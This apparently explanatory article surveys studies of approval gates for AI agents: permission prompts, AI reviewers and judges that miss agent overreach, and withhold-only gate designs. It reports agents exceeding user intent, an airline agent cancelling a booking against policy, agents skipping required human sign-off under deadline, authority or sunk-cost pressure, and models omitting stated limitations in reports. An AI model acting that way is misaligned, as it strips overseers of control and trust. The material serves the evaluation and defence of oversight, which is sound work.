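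Asking people less often may not make them more careful either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven, while people who decided only on actions that an AI reviewer referred to them blocked 53.9%, even though the reviewer had referred all seven.

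Participants who wrote rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of these actions when the agent asked. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, because the study took about 11 minutes. Some participants may have noticed extras such as $12 travel insurance and wanted them.

### When every step looks harmless

Even a careful reviewer can approve a harmful sequence if the approval prompt describes only the last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the request is forbidden because the file's contents came from the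 raw invoices.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
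| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the log and the statement of the combined effect could be due to chance. At 33.2 seconds each, 2,000 approvals with the better prompts would take more than 18 hours, compared with 9 hours with the short description. Detailed prompts therefore suit a few important moments, such as just before data leaves the company. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also state whether anyone can undo the action.

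### What AI reviewers miss

Anthropic's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

The system accepts some of those misses to avoid interruptions. Its fast filter missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones, which would mean about 170 false alarms in 2,000 actions. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter blocks, which reduces the false alarms to about eight but also releases some harmful actions.

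In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because some file edits skip the reviewer.

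A pleasant conversation can also mislead AI judges. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. In one case, an agent cancelled a booking against the airline's rules, but the conversation ended politely and the AI judge passed the episode. The judge passed 92.3% of the episodes that failed the benchmark's own scoring. It repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake.

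Human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden database changes in a sample of the episodes. The AI judge approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on what it was given to read, and the strongest judge model still approved 6. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the database should have changed with whether it did. But somebody must specify in advance which requests justify a change, and the program cannot tell whether an expected change was the right one.

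Im also had an AI model check each change before it was made, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the checking model rejected valid requests because it worked from a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity.

Important details can also disappear when one agent reports to another. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in senior roles that relied on other people's material. When the models acted as judges with access to the court record, they repeated a planted factual error in only 2.9% of rulings. But when they wrote reports on parliamentary inquiries, they left out both of the limitations a witness had stated in 20% to 65% of the claims they cited, depending on the model.

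The same models sided with a majority of vague peer reviews, against the paper's real outcome, in 20% to 71% of cases. A second senior agent, which had the same paper and reviews and made the final decision, still agreed with the first in 933 of 944 cases. So an agent that approves actions based on a colleague's summary may never learn that a test covered only part of the system, and a second approver may also miss this.

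Anthropic keeps the working agent's explanations from its reviewer so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving. As a result, the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

### Sign-off under pressure

A human sign-off step works only if the agent stops for it. Ding and Zhan (2026), in *Trains but Doesn't Learn*, tested whether agents would stop. The agents prepared customized AI models for customers and had to wait for a person to approve deployment. Some requests mentioned a deadline, somebody's authority or the money the customer had already spent. The table shows how often the agents waited for approval.

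| Model | No pressure | Deadline | Authority | Money already spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 87% | 20% | 10% |
| Average of the three | 100% | 96% | 73% | 47% |

These are cheaper, earlier models, and one of them never skipped the step. Three newer models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, performed it in all 360 trials. That result is still consistent with a failure rate of 0.8%. At that rate, an agent that reached 100 sign-off steps would have a 55% chance of skipping at least one.

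Under pressure, the earlier models still refused jobs that were impossible within the customer's limits. Ding and Zhan therefore recommend a gate that the agent cannot bypass, rather than more information about the risk. If the deployment software will not run without a person's approval, the agent cannot deploy on its own to meet a deadline, though the person may still give in to the pressure.

### Gates that can only withhold

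An AI reviewer is less dangerous if it can block actions that pass the fixed checks but can't release actions that fail them. If the fixed checks miss 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer independently misses 17%, together they miss 1.7%. Even if the reviewer misses everything the checks miss, the figure stays at 10%, so adding the reviewer doesn't increase false approvals unless agents respond by checking their own work less closely. However, either the checks or the reviewer can also stop a harmless action.

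Anthropic applies this principle to actions that send code or secrets outside the company. The AI reviewer can block these actions but is not supposed to approve them, so a user who wants one must run it personally or leave auto mode. The same reviewer can approve most other risky actions, and when it misses a problem, it wrongly approves the action.

In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) used scientific calculations with planted faults to test a reviewer whose only power was to withhold results. Under fixed rules that never called for extra tests, the reviewer released 37 wrong results out of 120. When it tested every result, it released no wrong ones and 112 correct ones, but used more than twice the resources. When it estimated the risk and tested selectively, it ran 31% fewer tests than testing everything and still released no wrong results, but it released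 only 100 correct ones.

The AI reviewer made no measurable difference. It had instructions to approve any result without an unresolved problem, and it approved every result it received. The safety came from the tests, and the experiment does not show how well a reviewer with real discretion would do. A gate can also withhold too much. When the risk estimate ignored where a result's inputs had come from, the gate released only 2 of 60 requested results on one of the two calculations, and held back all 20 that had no fault.

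Withholding approval is safe only when the agent can safely stop at that point. If an agent has deleted the old copy of a database and the approval gate then blocks the step that restores the new one, blocking that step causes the damage. The strict check has to come before the deletion and cover the whole sequence.
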